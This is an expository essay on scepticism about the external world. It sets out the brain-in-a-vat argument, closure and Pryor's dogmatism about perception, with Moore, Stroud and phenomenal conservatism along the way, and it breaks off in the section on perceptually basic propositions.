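# Do Seemings Give Reasons? Dogmatism about Perception and the Brain-in-a-Vat Argument

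## Brains in vats and the idea of justified belief

Scepticism about the external world is the view that perception gives nobody knowledge of their surroundings. The stronger form is that perception does not even give anyone a good reason to believe that their surroundings are one way rather than another. Almost no philosopher holds either view, but philosophers keep returning to them because some arguments lead from premises most people find plausible to a conclusion hardly anyone can accept. Echeverri (2025), in *Skepticism*, describes scepticism as the conclusion of a paradoxical argument about knowledge and reasons, and distinguishes this from the everyday picture of a stubborn person who rejects what others believe.

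According to one reply to the sceptic, someone who looks down and seems to see two hands has a reason to believe that there are hands there, without first having to establish that the senses are trustworthy. The general claim, which this report calls the seeming principle, is that if it seems to a person that P, then that person has reason to believe P, where P stands for any proposition. James Pryor defended the best-known version, which concerns perception, and called it "dogmatism", a technical label that has nothing to do with stubbornness.

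### The demon and the vat

The older of the two standard stories comes from Descartes (1641), who in *Meditations on First Philosophy* resolved to withhold belief from anything that was not entirely certain. The senses sometimes mislead people about small or distant things, but that alone gave him no reason to doubt that he was sitting by the fire in a winter dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. Dreams gave him a stronger reason for doubt, because he had often dreamt of sitting by that same fire while he lay undressed in bed, and he could find no certain mark that separates waking from sleep. Finally, he supposed that a powerful and deceitful demon produces all the appearances of sky, earth and colours, and he resolved to think of himself "as without hands, eyes, flesh, blood, or any of the senses".

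Descartes concluded that his everyday beliefs were uncertain, but he still thought them highly probable and much more reasonable to believe than to deny. The sceptic whom Pryor answers goes further and denies that perception makes such beliefs reasonable at all.

Hilary Putnam gave the modern story its classic form in 1981, although Jonathan Harrison and Robert Nozick had told versions of it earlier, as Peter Baumann notes in *Brains in Vats?* (2017). A scientist removes a person's brain, keeps it alive in a vat of nutrients, and connects the nerve endings to a computer that gives the victim the illusion that everything is normal. When the victim tries to raise a hand, the computer supplies the look and feel of a hand going up. The scientist can also erase all memory of the operation, so that it seems to the victim that life has always been like this. Putnam told the story to argue that we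 could not be in that position, which is a separate line of reply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* connects the story with the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep all of humanity in vats and feed it a virtual reality.

Most details of the brain-in-a-vat story are dispensable. Baumann removes them one at a time, including the surgery, the missing body, the wires and the evil scientist, and argues that none of them helps the sceptic. He also concludes, far more contentiously, that the whole story is useless to the sceptic. But the story does have to specify that the victim has no hands. A brain in a vat might have a pair of hands stitched on, and then having hands would not rule out being a brain in a vat. Sherrilyn Roush makes this point in *Closure on Skepticism* and draws a deflationary conclusion from it. She argues that a person with hands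 is trivially not a handless anything, just as that person is not a handless person with high blood pressure, and a doctor learns nothing about the person's blood pressure from that. The argument therefore needs the victim to be a handless brain in a vat having experiences as of hands, or a BIV for short. An experience "as of" hands is one in which there appear to be hands, whether or not any are there.

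Doubt about whether one is a BIV is unlike everyday doubt. In an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, Peter Klein imagines that Anne calls the bird in front of her a robin, and a friend doubts it because the breast looks too orange. A field guide with pictures of very orange robins would remove the doubt. Even the hero of *The Truman Show*, who unknowingly lives on a television set, eventually finds evidence of the deception. Nobody in a perfectly running vat can do anything comparable, because the computer would also produce the field guide, the second look and the friend's testimony.

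### The three-line argument

Black (2002), in *A Moorean Response to Brain-in-a-Vat Skepticism*, states the familiar argument in three lines. Put in the second person, it runs:

1. You do not know that you are not a BIV.
2. If you know that you have hands, then you know that you are not a BIV.
3. So you do not know that you have hands.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion about hands must reject line 1 or line 2. The same argument works for any proposition about the world that you take yourself to know and that would be false if you were a BIV, such as that you are sitting at a desk.

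Line 1 rests on the thought that you would have exactly the same experiences either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism* puts this in terms of evidence. Your evidence is the same whether you are a normal human being or a brain in a vat, so you cannot use it to work out which you are. Line 2 rests on the principle that if you know P, and know that P entails Q, then you know Q or can come to know it. Philosophers call this closure. Having hands plainly entails not being a handless brain. Closure looks like little more than the idea that people can extend their knowledge by deduction, though it comes in several forms and some philosophers reject it. In *Underdetermination and Closure*, Smith traces the modern form of the argument to Fred Dretske in 1970 and Nozick in 1981.

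### Knowledge, justification and what can defeat it

The three lines are about knowledge, whereas the seeming principle is about reasons and justification. To have justification for P is to have good enough grounds to believe it. On the usual view, knowledge requires justification and more. Juan Comesaña and Peter Klein, in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism*, use the example of the proposition that there are an even number of stars in the Milky Way. Someone who believed this and was right by luck would still not know it, because they would have no justification for the belief. Someone can also have good grounds for believing something false, and they then have justification without knowledge. So a sceptic who showed that perception gives no justification would also have shown that it gives no knowledge. Showing only that it gives no knowledge would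 leave open that our beliefs about the world are reasonable.

"Justified belief" is ambiguous between propositional and doxastic justification. Silva and Oliveira illustrate the difference with an example in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*. Suppose you know that Simon said he would be home and that he is reliable. You then have propositional justification for believing that Simon is probably home, even if you never consider where he is. If you form the belief because of what you know about Simon, it also has doxastic justification, meaning that you actually hold the belief on good grounds. If you form it on a whim and ignore those grounds, you still have propositional justification, but your belief lacks doxastic justification.

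It is hard to say what it takes to hold a belief on good grounds. Silva and Oliveira discuss a case of John Turri's in which two jurors both know of a defendant's motive, earlier threats and fingerprints on the weapon, and both infer guilt from these facts. One of them does so because she reads in tea leaves that such facts make guilt likely. Her belief is based on the right evidence, but something is still wrong with it. Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, sets such problems aside and asks only about propositional justification, which concerns what a person has good reason to believe, regardless of whether or how they use that reason. Several objections to the seeming principle look stronger or weaker depending on whether the critic has in mind propositional justification or holding a belief on good grounds.

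Justification can also be provisional. Suppose you walk into a room and the far wall looks red. On a common-sense view, you now have prima facie justification for believing that it is red, that is, justification that suffices for belief unless something defeats it. A defeater is evidence that removes or weakens the justification. If the decorator, whom you trust, tells you that the wall is white, you have a *rebutting* defeater, evidence that your belief is false. If you learn instead that red lamps light the room, you have an *undercutting* defeater. The lamps give you a reason to stop relying on how the wall looks, because it would look red in that light even if it were white, but they are no evidence that it is some other colour. Pryor's list of defeating evidence has one rebutting item, evidence for not-P, and three that belong more naturally with undercutting defeaters: evidence that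 perception cannot settle the matter in these circumstances, evidence that one's senses are malfunctioning, and evidence that explains away its seeming to one that P.

### Fallibilism

Fallibilism is the view that one can have knowledge on defeasible grounds, which are grounds that something could defeat and so do not guarantee the truth of what they support. In Smith's example, someone tells you that it is raining outside, and you have no reason to doubt their word. They could be lying or mistaken, so you could have the same experience even if it were not raining. You still have support for rain over no rain, and a fallibilist will add that if it is in fact raining, you can know it in this way. Not all good defeasible grounds are enough for knowledge. When a fair die lands out of sight, you have strong support for its not showing a six, as Smith also observes, yet few people would say that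 you know it. Fallibilism does not settle which defeasible grounds are enough.

Most philosophers are fallibilists, and Pryor thinks that anyone who believes in perceptual knowledge has to be one, because the senses offer only defeasible grounds. This matters for line 1 of the argument, which was quickly defended on the grounds that a BIV would have just the experiences you have. But if experience could never favour a proposition over a rival that fits the same experience equally well, Smith argues, it could support only what it guarantees, and you could not even have good reason to think it is raining when a friend tells you so. Pryor similarly objects to treating whatever is possible as an open question. Someone could have all your experiences while a demon deceives them, but it does not follow that, for all you know, you are that person.

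Line 1 may still be true. Some philosophers find it obvious without argument, and a sceptic may have better support for it than the bare possibility of error. But that possibility is a problem only for those who expect perception to provide certainty, which fallibilists do not.

### Moore's proof and two ways of answering the sceptic

Kant called it a scandal that philosophy had no satisfactory proof of the existence of things outside us. Moore (1939) offered one in *Proof of an External World*, the most famous reply to scepticism. He held up both hands and said, with a gesture of the right, "Here is one hand", and, with a gesture of the left, "and here is another". He concluded that two human hands existed, and therefore that external things existed.

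Moore seriously meant this as a proof, and he named three conditions that it met: the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew the premise to be true, and the conclusion followed from it. He thought people accept proofs of this kind all the time. If A says a page has three misprints and B doubts it, A can settle the matter by pointing to one, then another, then a third.

Moore expected his audience to be dissatisfied because they would also want a proof of the premise about his hands. If someone suspected that one of the hands was artificial, that person could come up and press it, but Moore saw no way to prove the premise in general. For one thing, he would have to prove that he was not dreaming, and although he claimed conclusive evidence that he was awake, he could not say what all of that evidence was. He denied that this mattered because, he wrote, "I can know things, which I cannot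 prove", and he counted the premise among them.

In another lecture, *Certainty*, Moore reversed the sceptic's argument. He accepted that if he did not know that he was not dreaming, he did not know that he was standing up. But he did know that he was standing up, he argued, so he also knew that he was not dreaming. Each side can argue from the same conditional, and Moore claimed only that his argument was as good as his opponent's unless the opponent had better reasons. Black applies the same reversal to the vat argument. The Moorean accepts line 2, insists that she knows she has hands, and concludes that line 1 is false.

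Taken by itself that is a stand-off. Moore tried to tip it by comparing how certain the competing claims are. Bertrand Russell had argued that nobody knows for certain such a thing as "This is a pencil"; Moore counted four assumptions behind the argument and replied that he was more certain of the pencil than of any of them. Pryor agrees that it is more reasonable to reject the sceptic's premises than to accept the conclusion, but points out that Moore has not yet explained how to defuse the argument. Confidence that one of the premises is false does not reveal which one, or why it looked true. Moore's other idea, that one can know a thing without being able to prove it, is the one that Pryor takes up and turns into a theory of perception. (Whether going through Moore's proof could give anybody a *new* reason to believe its conclusion is a further question.)

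How good the theory has to be depends on its purpose, and Pryor distinguishes two projects. The *ambitious* project is to refute sceptics on their own terms, by establishing from premises they would grant that we can have knowledge and justified beliefs about things such as hands. Pryor thinks its prospects are somewhat dim. A sceptic about the external world grants no premises about it, and the remaining premises offer little support for the conclusion that we can have such knowledge or justified beliefs.

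The *modest* project is to establish to our own satisfaction that we can know and justifiably believe such things, without contradicting obvious facts about perception. Since we only have to satisfy ourselves, we may use anything we have good reason to accept, including things that a sceptic would dispute. Pryor is willing to concede that perception gives no certainty, and that a person could have all of our experiences while every one of them was false. The project is still hard, because we ourselves find the premises that create the problem plausible. To complete it, we have to find the false premise and show that we can give it up without losing what we ordinarily believe about perception. Dogmatism is Pryor's attempt at this second project, so its failure to persuade a determined sceptic is no objection to it.

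## Pryor's reconstruction of the sceptic's argument

The three-line argument is still the usual way to present the problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also bases its argument for Cartesian scepticism on closure. Pryor thinks this version makes the sceptic too easy to answer, so he builds a stronger one before replying to it. He uses Descartes's demon in place of the vat, which makes no important difference. The demon deceives you, in Pryor's sense, if your perceptual experiences are false appearances it presents to you, whether or not you believe them.

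### Faults in the standard argument

Pryor first complains that the sceptic gives no support for the opening premise, that you do not know that no demon is deceiving you. Nozick and others find this premise obvious, but Moore and others find it just as obvious that you do know this, so they can reject the argument at its first step. Leite (2009), in *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, compares the sceptic's argument to arguing that we are not in the twenty-first century, because if we were, the year would be after 1999, and it is not. That argument is valid, but it gives nobody a reason to accept its conclusion. Yet many philosophers who do not accept the premise about the demon still feel that the sceptic's reasoning has some force, so Pryor infers that the force must come from something other than that premise.

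The standard argument also does not cover dreaming. Closure applies only to what your belief rules out, and having hands does not rule out dreaming that you have them. Stroud (1984), in *The Significance of Philosophical Scepticism*, illustrates this with Moore's story of a Duke of Devonshire who dreamt he was giving a speech in the House of Lords and woke to find that he was giving one. What he dreamt was true, but he did not know it by dreaming it. In Stroud's more everyday example, a juror believes witnesses who say that a suspect was in Cleveland on the night of the crime. If the witnesses made the story up, the juror does not know that the suspect was there, even if by coincidence he was.

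To cover such cases Stroud suggests a stronger principle: to know P, you must know the falsity of whatever you know to be incompatible with your *knowing* P. Pryor points out that this amounts to closure plus the "KK principle", according to which anyone who knows P also knows that they know it. Suppose you know that you have hands, and know it by sight. By the KK principle, you know that you know it. You also know that you could not know it in this way if you were dreaming, so by closure you know that you are not dreaming. But the KK principle is controversial. As Wright (1991), in *Scepticism and Dreaming*, notes, people who think of knowledge as a reliable connection to the facts often doubt it, since you could have the connection without knowing that you have it. (Wright suspects that this doubt involves a slip.)

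The most serious fault for Pryor's purposes appears when we replace "know" with "be justified". The opening premise is then that you cannot be justified in believing that no demon is deceiving you, and there is no obvious reason to accept this. Knowledge requires truth, so the demon's victim cannot know that there is no deception. But a justified belief can be false and can have a strange hidden cause, so both you and the victim might have good grounds for believing that there is no deception.

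Wright finds the same weakness in the dreaming argument. In his office, he sees his own desk and the usual view from the window, and the coffee he remembers making looks, smells and tastes like coffee. Even if none of this guarantees that he is awake, it is surely reasonable for him to think so. If the sceptic has an argument only against knowledge, we can make what Wright calls a "Russellian Retreat", after Bertrand Russell, and settle for justified opinion. Wright repairs the argument by changing its target to what he calls warrant, which does not require truth but does depend on how you really came by the belief. If you believe that it is raining because you dreamt it, the belief is unwarranted, however reasonable it seems to you and even if it is raining. Pryor wants a sceptic who attacks the grounds available from the believer's own point of view, so he keeps justification as the target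 and rebuilds the premises.

### Epistemic priority

If you ask an ordinary fallibilist how she knows that no demon is deceiving her, she will probably say that she is having experiences of hands and tables, and that, as she can see, there really are hands and tables around her. Pryor's sceptic can grant that she has reasons and need only point out that they come partly from perception. The sceptic can then replace the bald premise with a milder one: if you have any justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis, it rests in part on what perception justifies you in believing about your surroundings. Pryor finds this very plausible. The demon hypothesis is not absurd, so we cannot dismiss it out of hand, and it is natural to think that our case against it draws on what we know about the world.

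The sceptic now needs a reason to say that you must have justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis *before* perception can justify anything. Pryor uses "before" to mean epistemic priority, not priority in time. In his terms, your justification for one proposition is antecedent to your justification for another if your reasons for the first do not presuppose or rest on your reasons for the second.

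He gives the example of a detective whose grounds for believing the butler committed the murder depend on the assumption that the murderer was left-handed. If someone asks why the murderer must have been left-handed, the detective cannot answer that the butler is left-handed and the butler did it, because that would beg the question. She needs a reason to think the murderer was left-handed that does not rely on the butler's guilt.

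In another example, you are driving and your gas gauge appears to read "E". This justifies you in believing that you are out of gas. But you suspect, for no good reason, that you are hallucinating the gauge, so you believe neither that it reads "E" nor that you are out of gas. Because the suspicion is groundless, you still have justification for both beliefs, and your justification for believing that you are out of gas still rests on your justification for believing that the gauge reads "E". Priority is therefore a relation between a person's *justifications*, and it can hold even when the person has none of the beliefs and has made no inference. So pointing out that perceptual beliefs are spontaneous, and that nobody stops to think about demons first, does not answer the sceptic's demand for antecedent justification.

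Priority can differ between people, because you and I may have different evidence for the same two propositions. Accepting priority also doesn't commit anyone to foundationalism, the view that all justification goes back to beliefs that need no support from others. A coherentist, who thinks that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, can agree that what you have reason to believe about the tank rests on what you have reason to believe about the gauge. They will only add that your reasons about the gauge rest on others, such as reasons to think your eyes are reliable.

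### Why closure does not give the sceptic priority

Ordinary closure does not restrict how you come to know what follows from the things you know. If you know that you have hands and infer that you are not a handless brain, you satisfy the principle, even though your knowledge of the conclusion rests on your knowledge of the premise.

One might therefore try to build priority into the principle. Pryor calls the result Strengthened Closure: if you know that P entails Q, you know P only if you are in a position to know Q antecedently. But this is far too strong, because it would prevent anyone from learning anything by deduction. When you learn Q by deducing it from P, you base your knowledge of Q on your knowledge of P. Under Strengthened Closure, you could not know P unless you had some other way of knowing Q.

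Leite shows that the strengthened principle would do even more damage, ruling out almost all knowledge. Suppose you are looking at a cow, and you know that if it is a cow, it is not a chicken. By the principle, to know that it is a cow, you must know antecedently that it is not a chicken. But every proposition entails itself, so to know that it is not a chicken, you would have to know this antecedently to knowing it. That is impossible, so you do not know that the animal is a cow. A defender could make an exception for a proposition's entailing itself, but Pryor's objection about deduction would remain.

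### The argument against perceptual justification

Since no general principle about entailment will do, Pryor suggests that the sceptic should appeal to something special about demons, vats and dreams. He calls an alternative "bad" if it has the special features of the sceptic's scenarios, whatever those turn out to be. He then formulates a principle about knowledge, SPK (the "Skeptical Principle about Knowledge"), and a matching principle about justification, SPJ. According to SPK, you can know P on the basis of certain experiences only if you are in a position to know, antecedently to knowing P on that basis, that every bad alternative is false. SPJ makes the same demand with justification in place of knowledge, and the argument runs as follows:

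1. If you have justification for believing that no demon is deceiving you, it rests in part on perceptual justification for beliefs about the external world.
2. (SPJ) Experiences or other grounds E give you justification for believing P only if, for every alternative that is bad relative to E and P, you have antecedent justification for believing that it is false. This justification must not rest on or presuppose your E-based justification for P.
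3. The demon hypothesis is bad relative to any course of experience and any perceptual belief.
4. So perception justifies you in a belief about the external world only if you have antecedent justification for believing that no demon is deceiving you. (From 2 and 3.)
5. So you have no justification for believing that no demon is deceiving you. (From 1 and 4.)
6. So perception gives you no justification for any belief about the external world. (From 4 and 5.)

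The step to line 5 is a *reductio*. Suppose, for contradiction, that you have justification for believing that no demon is deceiving you. By line 1, it rests partly on some perceptual justification, say for believing that there is a table in front of you. By line 4, you have this justification about the table only if you also have justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis that does not rest on it. But your justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis does rest on it. So you lack perceptual justification about the table after all, which is a contradiction.

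Another perceptual belief, say one about a lamp, would not help, because you would need justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis before your experience could justify that belief. That justification would have to come from the belief about the table, which would be circular, or from a third perceptual belief with the same need. This argument assumes that dependence is transitive, so that whatever depends on the belief about the lamp also depends on whatever supports that belief. The assumption is natural, and Leite makes it explicit in his discussion of priority.

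In the justification version of the three-line argument, the sceptic assumed without argument that we have no justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis. Here the sceptic argues for that claim and reaches it at line 5. The argument now depends mostly on SPJ.

SPJ is not obviously false, since it is somewhat plausible that we may rely on our senses only if we already have some right to assume that they are not deceiving us. In *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, Silins describes a closely related view, conservatism, which compares experience to a gas gauge. A gauge justifies you in thinking the tank is empty only together with background information that it is not malfunctioning. Conservatives think that experience likewise justifies beliefs only with the help of independent justification for rejecting sceptical hypotheses. They usually add that we have this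 justification, and so avoid the sceptic's conclusion. Pryor himself accepts a demand like SPJ's for some beliefs and some undermining hypotheses, but denies that it applies to perceptual beliefs and the sceptic's scenarios.

A sceptic could also defend SPJ without claiming that perceptual justification rests on antecedent justification for rejecting the demon hypothesis. The antecedent justification would then be necessary for perceptual justification but would not support it. Pryor grants that this is possible, but he does not see how anyone could motivate it. If perceptual justification does not rest on your reasons for rejecting the demon hypothesis, it is unclear why those reasons would have to be independent of perception.

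### What makes an alternative "bad"

Pryor offers the sceptic two accounts of what makes an alternative bad. On one, an alternative is bad if you recognise that it is incompatible with what you believe, but you would have the same experiences if it held. When you seem to see a zebra at the zoo, your experience would most likely be the same if the animal were a mule painted to look like a zebra, and exactly the same if a demon were deceiving you. This account fits the common thought that you cannot tell whether a demon is deceiving you, but it does not cover dreaming, because dreaming that you have hands is compatible with having them.

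On the other account, which appeals to undermining, an alternative is bad if learning that it held would give you reason to doubt that your experiences were a trustworthy basis for beliefs about the world. Dreaming and being deceived by a demon are both bad alternatives in this sense. Learning that you were dreaming would not prove that your hands were missing, but it would give you reason to stop relying on how things look.

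The same-experience account seems to count too many alternatives as bad. Suppose Smith's fair die has landed out of sight, and you have a well-supported belief that it does not show a six. The alternative that it *does* show a six is incompatible with your belief, and you would have the same grounds if it were true, so it counts as bad. SPJ would then require you to have a justification for denying that the die shows a six which does not rest on your grounds for denying it. You have none, so SPJ would leave you with no justification for a sensible belief. A sceptic who defines "bad" this way has to make an exception for the die and explain why the demon is not an exception as well. The undermining account avoids the problem, because learning that the die had landed on six would show you that your belief was false but give you no reason to think the die unfair.

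Leite's objection to deriving priority from undermining uses a deliberately silly hypothesis. Suppose someone suggests that anyone with a brunet parent is terrible at evaluating evidence and has badly distorted senses, but never notices because the gaps are filled in. Leite has a brunet parent. If the hypothesis were true, he would be unreliable about everything he could cite against it, so he has no independent grounds for rejecting it. But he is plainly entitled to dismiss it, starting from the fact that there is no reason to believe it. If someone replies that his sensory experience does count against the hypothesis, even though it would be worthless if the hypothesis were true, Leite says we can make the same reply about the demon.

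A determined sceptic could add the brunet hypothesis to the list of things nobody can rule out. But Leite's target is the claim that our *ordinary* standards already commit us to something like SPJ, and the example is strong against that claim. *So Was Moore Basically Right* (2025) disputes his broader view that these ordinary commitments are enough to answer the sceptic, arguing that the best sceptical paradoxes arise from within them.

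Pryor does not insist that the sceptic find a general definition, since perhaps we just have intuitions about particular cases, such as dreams and demons. But he thinks the sceptic should give some explanation of why we have to rule out *these* alternatives antecedently, given that we do not have to do so for every alternative.

### Stroud's regress

Pryor finds the demand he attributes to the sceptic in a real sceptical argument, Stroud's well-known treatment of dreaming. Stroud considers a "straightforward" response to Descartes, on which you must know that you are not dreaming in order to know anything about the world through the senses, and often you do know it. Stroud thinks this response fails completely.

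Suppose there is a test that only a waking person can pass. Descartes would have to know that there is such a test, which is a fact about the world and not just about the course of his experience. Even if we grant that he knows this, he would also have to know that he has passed the test and not merely dreamt that he passed. Since people can dream anything they can experience while awake, he would need a second test to establish this, and then a third. Stroud concludes that if knowing that you are awake is a condition of knowing anything about the world, you can never meet that condition.

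Pryor objects that this does not follow if the condition is merely *necessary*. Stroud's reasoning would then be that you can know you are awake only if you know some other fact, such as that you passed the test, and that you can know this other fact only if you know you are awake. It follows only that you know both facts or neither. Leite gives an example. He knows that he is on the graduate faculty of his university and that he is entitled to serve on doctoral committees there. He also knows that nobody there has one status without the other, so he could hardly know one of these facts about himself without knowing the other. This circle is harmless because neither piece of knowledge has to come first.

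The conclusion does follow if the condition is a *precondition*. To know that you are awake, you must already know that you passed the test, and to know that you passed it, you must already know that you are awake. If "already" marks a one-way relation of priority, nobody can satisfy both demands. Stroud repeatedly calls the condition necessary and does not mention priority, but Pryor concludes that Stroud's argument needs priority, and hence needs SPK. *Shattering a Cartesian Sceptical Dream* (2004) identifies a related demand in the dreaming argument, that knowing you are not dreaming be an extra, distinct piece of knowledge.

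Wright suggests a different source for the regress, which he thinks may be present in Stroud's text. If a belief's warrant depends on your carrying out a procedure properly, the procedure cannot give you more warrant for the belief than you have *independently* for thinking that you carried it out properly. If you measure a skirting board, you can trust the result only as far as you can trust your measuring. Likewise, if you pinch yourself to find out whether you are awake, the pinch cannot give you more warrant for believing that you are awake than you already had for thinking that you really pinched yourself and did not dream it. The word "independently" reintroduces the priority requirement, and Wright's principle gives a reason for it. But the principle covers only warrant that comes from carrying out a procedure, so it would support SPJ for ordinary perceptual beliefs only if seeming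 to see your hands counts as carrying one out.

### Who denies which premise

The argument from SPJ is valid, so anyone who thinks that perception justifies beliefs about the world has to reject a premise. Pryor sorts the available replies as follows:

- Philosophers who think we have non-perceptual grounds for rejecting the demon hypothesis, such as a general presumption that our senses work, deny that our justification for rejecting it must rest partly on perception.
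- Relevant alternatives theorists deny SPJ because they think you need antecedent grounds only against the bad alternatives that are relevant in your situation.
- Some externalists about justification deny SPJ because they think a perceptual belief only has to be reliable, whether or not you have any evidence that it is.
- Some coherentists deny SPJ because they think that "There are hands" and "No demon is deceiving me" can each be part of your reason for the other, so that neither has to come first.
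- Dogmatists deny SPJ because they think an experience as of hands gives you justification that does not rest on justification for anything else.

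## What the principle says and how it blocks the sceptic

The dogmatist's answer to SPJ depends on how much justification an experience can provide by itself. Philosophers have stated the underlying principle in several ways, some of which are too weak to support the answer.

### Wordings of the principle

The seeming principle is the most general: if it seems to S that P, then S has reason for P. A seeming is a conscious state in which things appear to a person to be a certain way. So "it seems" does not express hesitation here, as it does in "it seems to be raining, but I'm not sure". Moretti, in *Phenomenal Conservatism*, also sets aside the comparative use, as when someone says that a barking dog seems to be a wolf, meaning only that it resembles one. A seeming is also different from a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, which Brogaard and Gatzia discuss in *Dogmatism, Seemings, and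 Non-Deductive Inferential Justification*, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one line look longer, even to someone who knows that the lines are equal.

Perceptual seemings are the central case, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism* gives examples of other kinds. When you think about it, it can seem that nothing completely blue is also red. You can also seem to remember eating a tomatillo cake, or seem to notice that you are slightly thirsty.

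The main published relatives of the principle are these:

- John Pollock, writing from the 1970s on, held that when a thing looks red to you, its looking that way is a prima facie reason for you to think it red.
- Pryor (2000) holds that an experience as of P thereby gives you prima facie justification for believing P, and gives it immediately.
- Michael Huemer (2001) held that if it seems to you that P, you thereby have prima facie justification, at least, for believing P.
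- Huemer (2007) held that, provided there are no defeaters, its seeming to you that P thereby gives you some justification for believing P, though perhaps only a little.

They differ in scope. Pollock's view covers apparent memories as well as perception. Huemer's covers seemings of every kind, and he calls it *phenomenal conservatism*. Pryor's covers only perceptual experience, so the general wording is not his. Chudnoff, in *Seemings and Justification*, describes dogmatism about perception as simply phenomenal conservatism restricted to perceptual seemings. (Despite its name, phenomenal conservatism is opposed to the conservatism that Silins describes.)

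The seeming principle does not contain the word "thereby". Chudnoff distinguishes the claim that when it seems to you that P you often *have* justification for P from the claim that you often *thereby* have it. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that seemings never justify anything. Earl Conee, for example, suggests that things often seem true to us because we have evidence for them, and that the evidence provides the justification.

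A conservative can also accept the seeming principle as it stands. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007) sets out a conservative diagnosis on which an experience counts as evidence for P only in an informational context that includes the existence of a material world broadly open to our senses. If everyone is entitled to take this for granted, then whenever there seem to be hands in front of you, you have reason to believe that there are hands, but your reason rests partly on the entitlement. A conservative of this kind accepts both the seeming principle and SPJ. To contradict SPJ, a dogmatist has to add that the seeming gives you the reason by itself.

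### How much reason a seeming gives

Suppose something moves at the edge of a foggy field, and for an instant it seems to you to be a deer. You now have some support for believing it is a deer, but probably not enough to justify believing it. Then the fog lifts, and there seems to be a deer ten metres away in plain view. Now you have enough support, unless something defeats it. Knowledge requires more. If you are looking at a lifelike model, and a real deer happens to be standing behind it, your belief that there is a deer there is reasonable and true, but you don't know that there is one.

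A "reason for P" could mean some support for P, enough support for belief, or enough for knowledge. Huemer claims only some support in his 2007 principle, as do Brogaard and Gatzia in their version of dogmatism. Moretti takes Huemer's 2001 principle to mean enough support for belief, and reports that Huemer dropped it because a hazy, wavering or fleeting seeming could hardly give that much. Moretti keeps the stronger principle but applies it only to clear and firm seemings, which he thinks most of the debate is about.

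Pryor also means the prima facie justification in his principle to be enough for belief. But he adds in a note that it may be slight. You might have more justification for believing P than for believing not-P, but too little to know P. That is a rather low bar, since someone whose evidence only slightly favours P may do better to suspend judgement. Pryor thinks experience often gives us much more justification than this, and often enough for knowledge. He calls that further claim dogmatism about perceptual *knowledge*, and he does not try to establish it in the 2000 paper.

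The sceptic Pryor answers concludes that perception gives *no* justification for any belief about the world. Even a little justification would make that conclusion false, but the sceptic could concede this and still maintain that it is never reasonable to believe that there are hands. Pryor's modest project was to keep our ordinary view that such beliefs are reasonable, so his reply works only if seemings give enough justification for belief, at least when they are clear and ordinary. They don't have to give enough for knowledge, but if they don't, the three-line argument about knowledge would still need an answer.

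Pryor allows that all our perceptual beliefs may owe part of their justification to how well they fit with our other beliefs. He claims only that they have *some* immediate justification. But suppose that experience gives you a little immediate justification for believing that there are hands, and that you can reach the level needed for belief only with the help of independent reasons to think you are not a BIV. Then a sceptic could restate SPJ as a condition on having *enough* justification for belief, and run the argument again. To block this version, the immediate justification has to be enough for belief on its own. Pryor says in a note that he believes it is sometimes enough even for knowledge, but that he will not defend this there.

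### What "immediate" means

Your justification for a proposition is immediate if it does not rest on any justification you have for other propositions, and mediate if it does. Brogaard and Gatzia give an example of mediate justification. When you see a tall, slim, short-haired, S-shaped dog with a long tail, you have justification for believing that it is a greyhound, but this depends on your justified assumptions about what greyhounds look like.

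Immediacy is less demanding than it sounds. Pryor thinks that many philosophers have rejected immediate perceptual justification because they confused immediacy with something else, such as infallibility. Immediacy concerns where justification comes from, not how strong it is. For example, you ordinarily know your reasons for acting without consulting evidence, but you can be wrong about them. You might have had two motives and be mistaken about which one moved you.

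An immediately justified belief also need not be self-evident. A proposition is self-evident if anyone who understands it thereby has justification for believing it, as with the proposition that 1 = 1. Understanding the proposition that there is a hand here gives nobody any reason to believe it, so you also need the experience.

The belief isn't *self-justifying* either, meaning that holding it isn't enough to justify it. A self-justifying belief would stay justified for as long as you held it, but your justification for believing that there is a hand here may disappear when you look away and someone moves the hand. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes phenomenal conservatism from the view that believing P gives you some justification for P, and repeats an objection to that view from Richard Foley. Suppose your evidence for P is almost good enough, and you believe P anyway.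 On that view, your believing P could supply the missing justification, which is absurd. It isn't absurd for a *seeming* that P to supply it, because a seeming is not the belief it supports.

Finally, Pryor argues that a belief can be immediately justified even if you need other beliefs in order to hold it. You need the concept of solidity to think that a table is solid, and you may need many beliefs about how solid things behave to have that concept. But your justification for thinking the table solid need not come from those beliefs. Pryor compares this to a priori knowledge, whose justification does not come from experience. You may need experience to acquire the concepts in a proposition and still know it a priori.

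On Pryor's view, simply having the experience gives you justification for the perceptual belief. You do not have to notice that you are having it, or reason from the premise "I am having an experience as of hands". For this reason he thinks it misleading to call experiences our evidence for perceptual beliefs. He compares this to the way a justified belief that P and Q gives you justification for believing P. Having the justified belief in the conjunction is enough, and you don't need to reflect that you have it and use that fact as a premise.

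Dogmatists differ here from most other fallibilists. An ordinary fallibilist might say that you have experiences as of hands, that real hands best explain them, and that you therefore have good though inconclusive grounds for believing in the hands. The sceptic can accept the premise about your experiences, so it doesn't beg the question. Pryor does not deny that people can have such an argument, but he denies that they need one to have justification. On his view, a person could have justification for believing that there are hands and be unable to offer any argument that didn't assume what the sceptic doubts.

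Pryor answers the worry that the principle licenses belief without reasons by distinguishing having a justification from giving one. He quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a small child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it against attack. He also does not think that having justification for P requires justification for believing that you have it, or that your senses are reliable.

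### A light ahead and a policeman ahead

Not everything we believe on the basis of perception has immediate justification. You may see at once that a car is a Honda Accord, but you would not have justification for believing this if you knew nothing about cars. Pryor therefore restricts his official principle to what he calls *perceptually basic* propositions, which are those you seem to perceive to be true, but not in virtue of seeming to perceive that something else is true.

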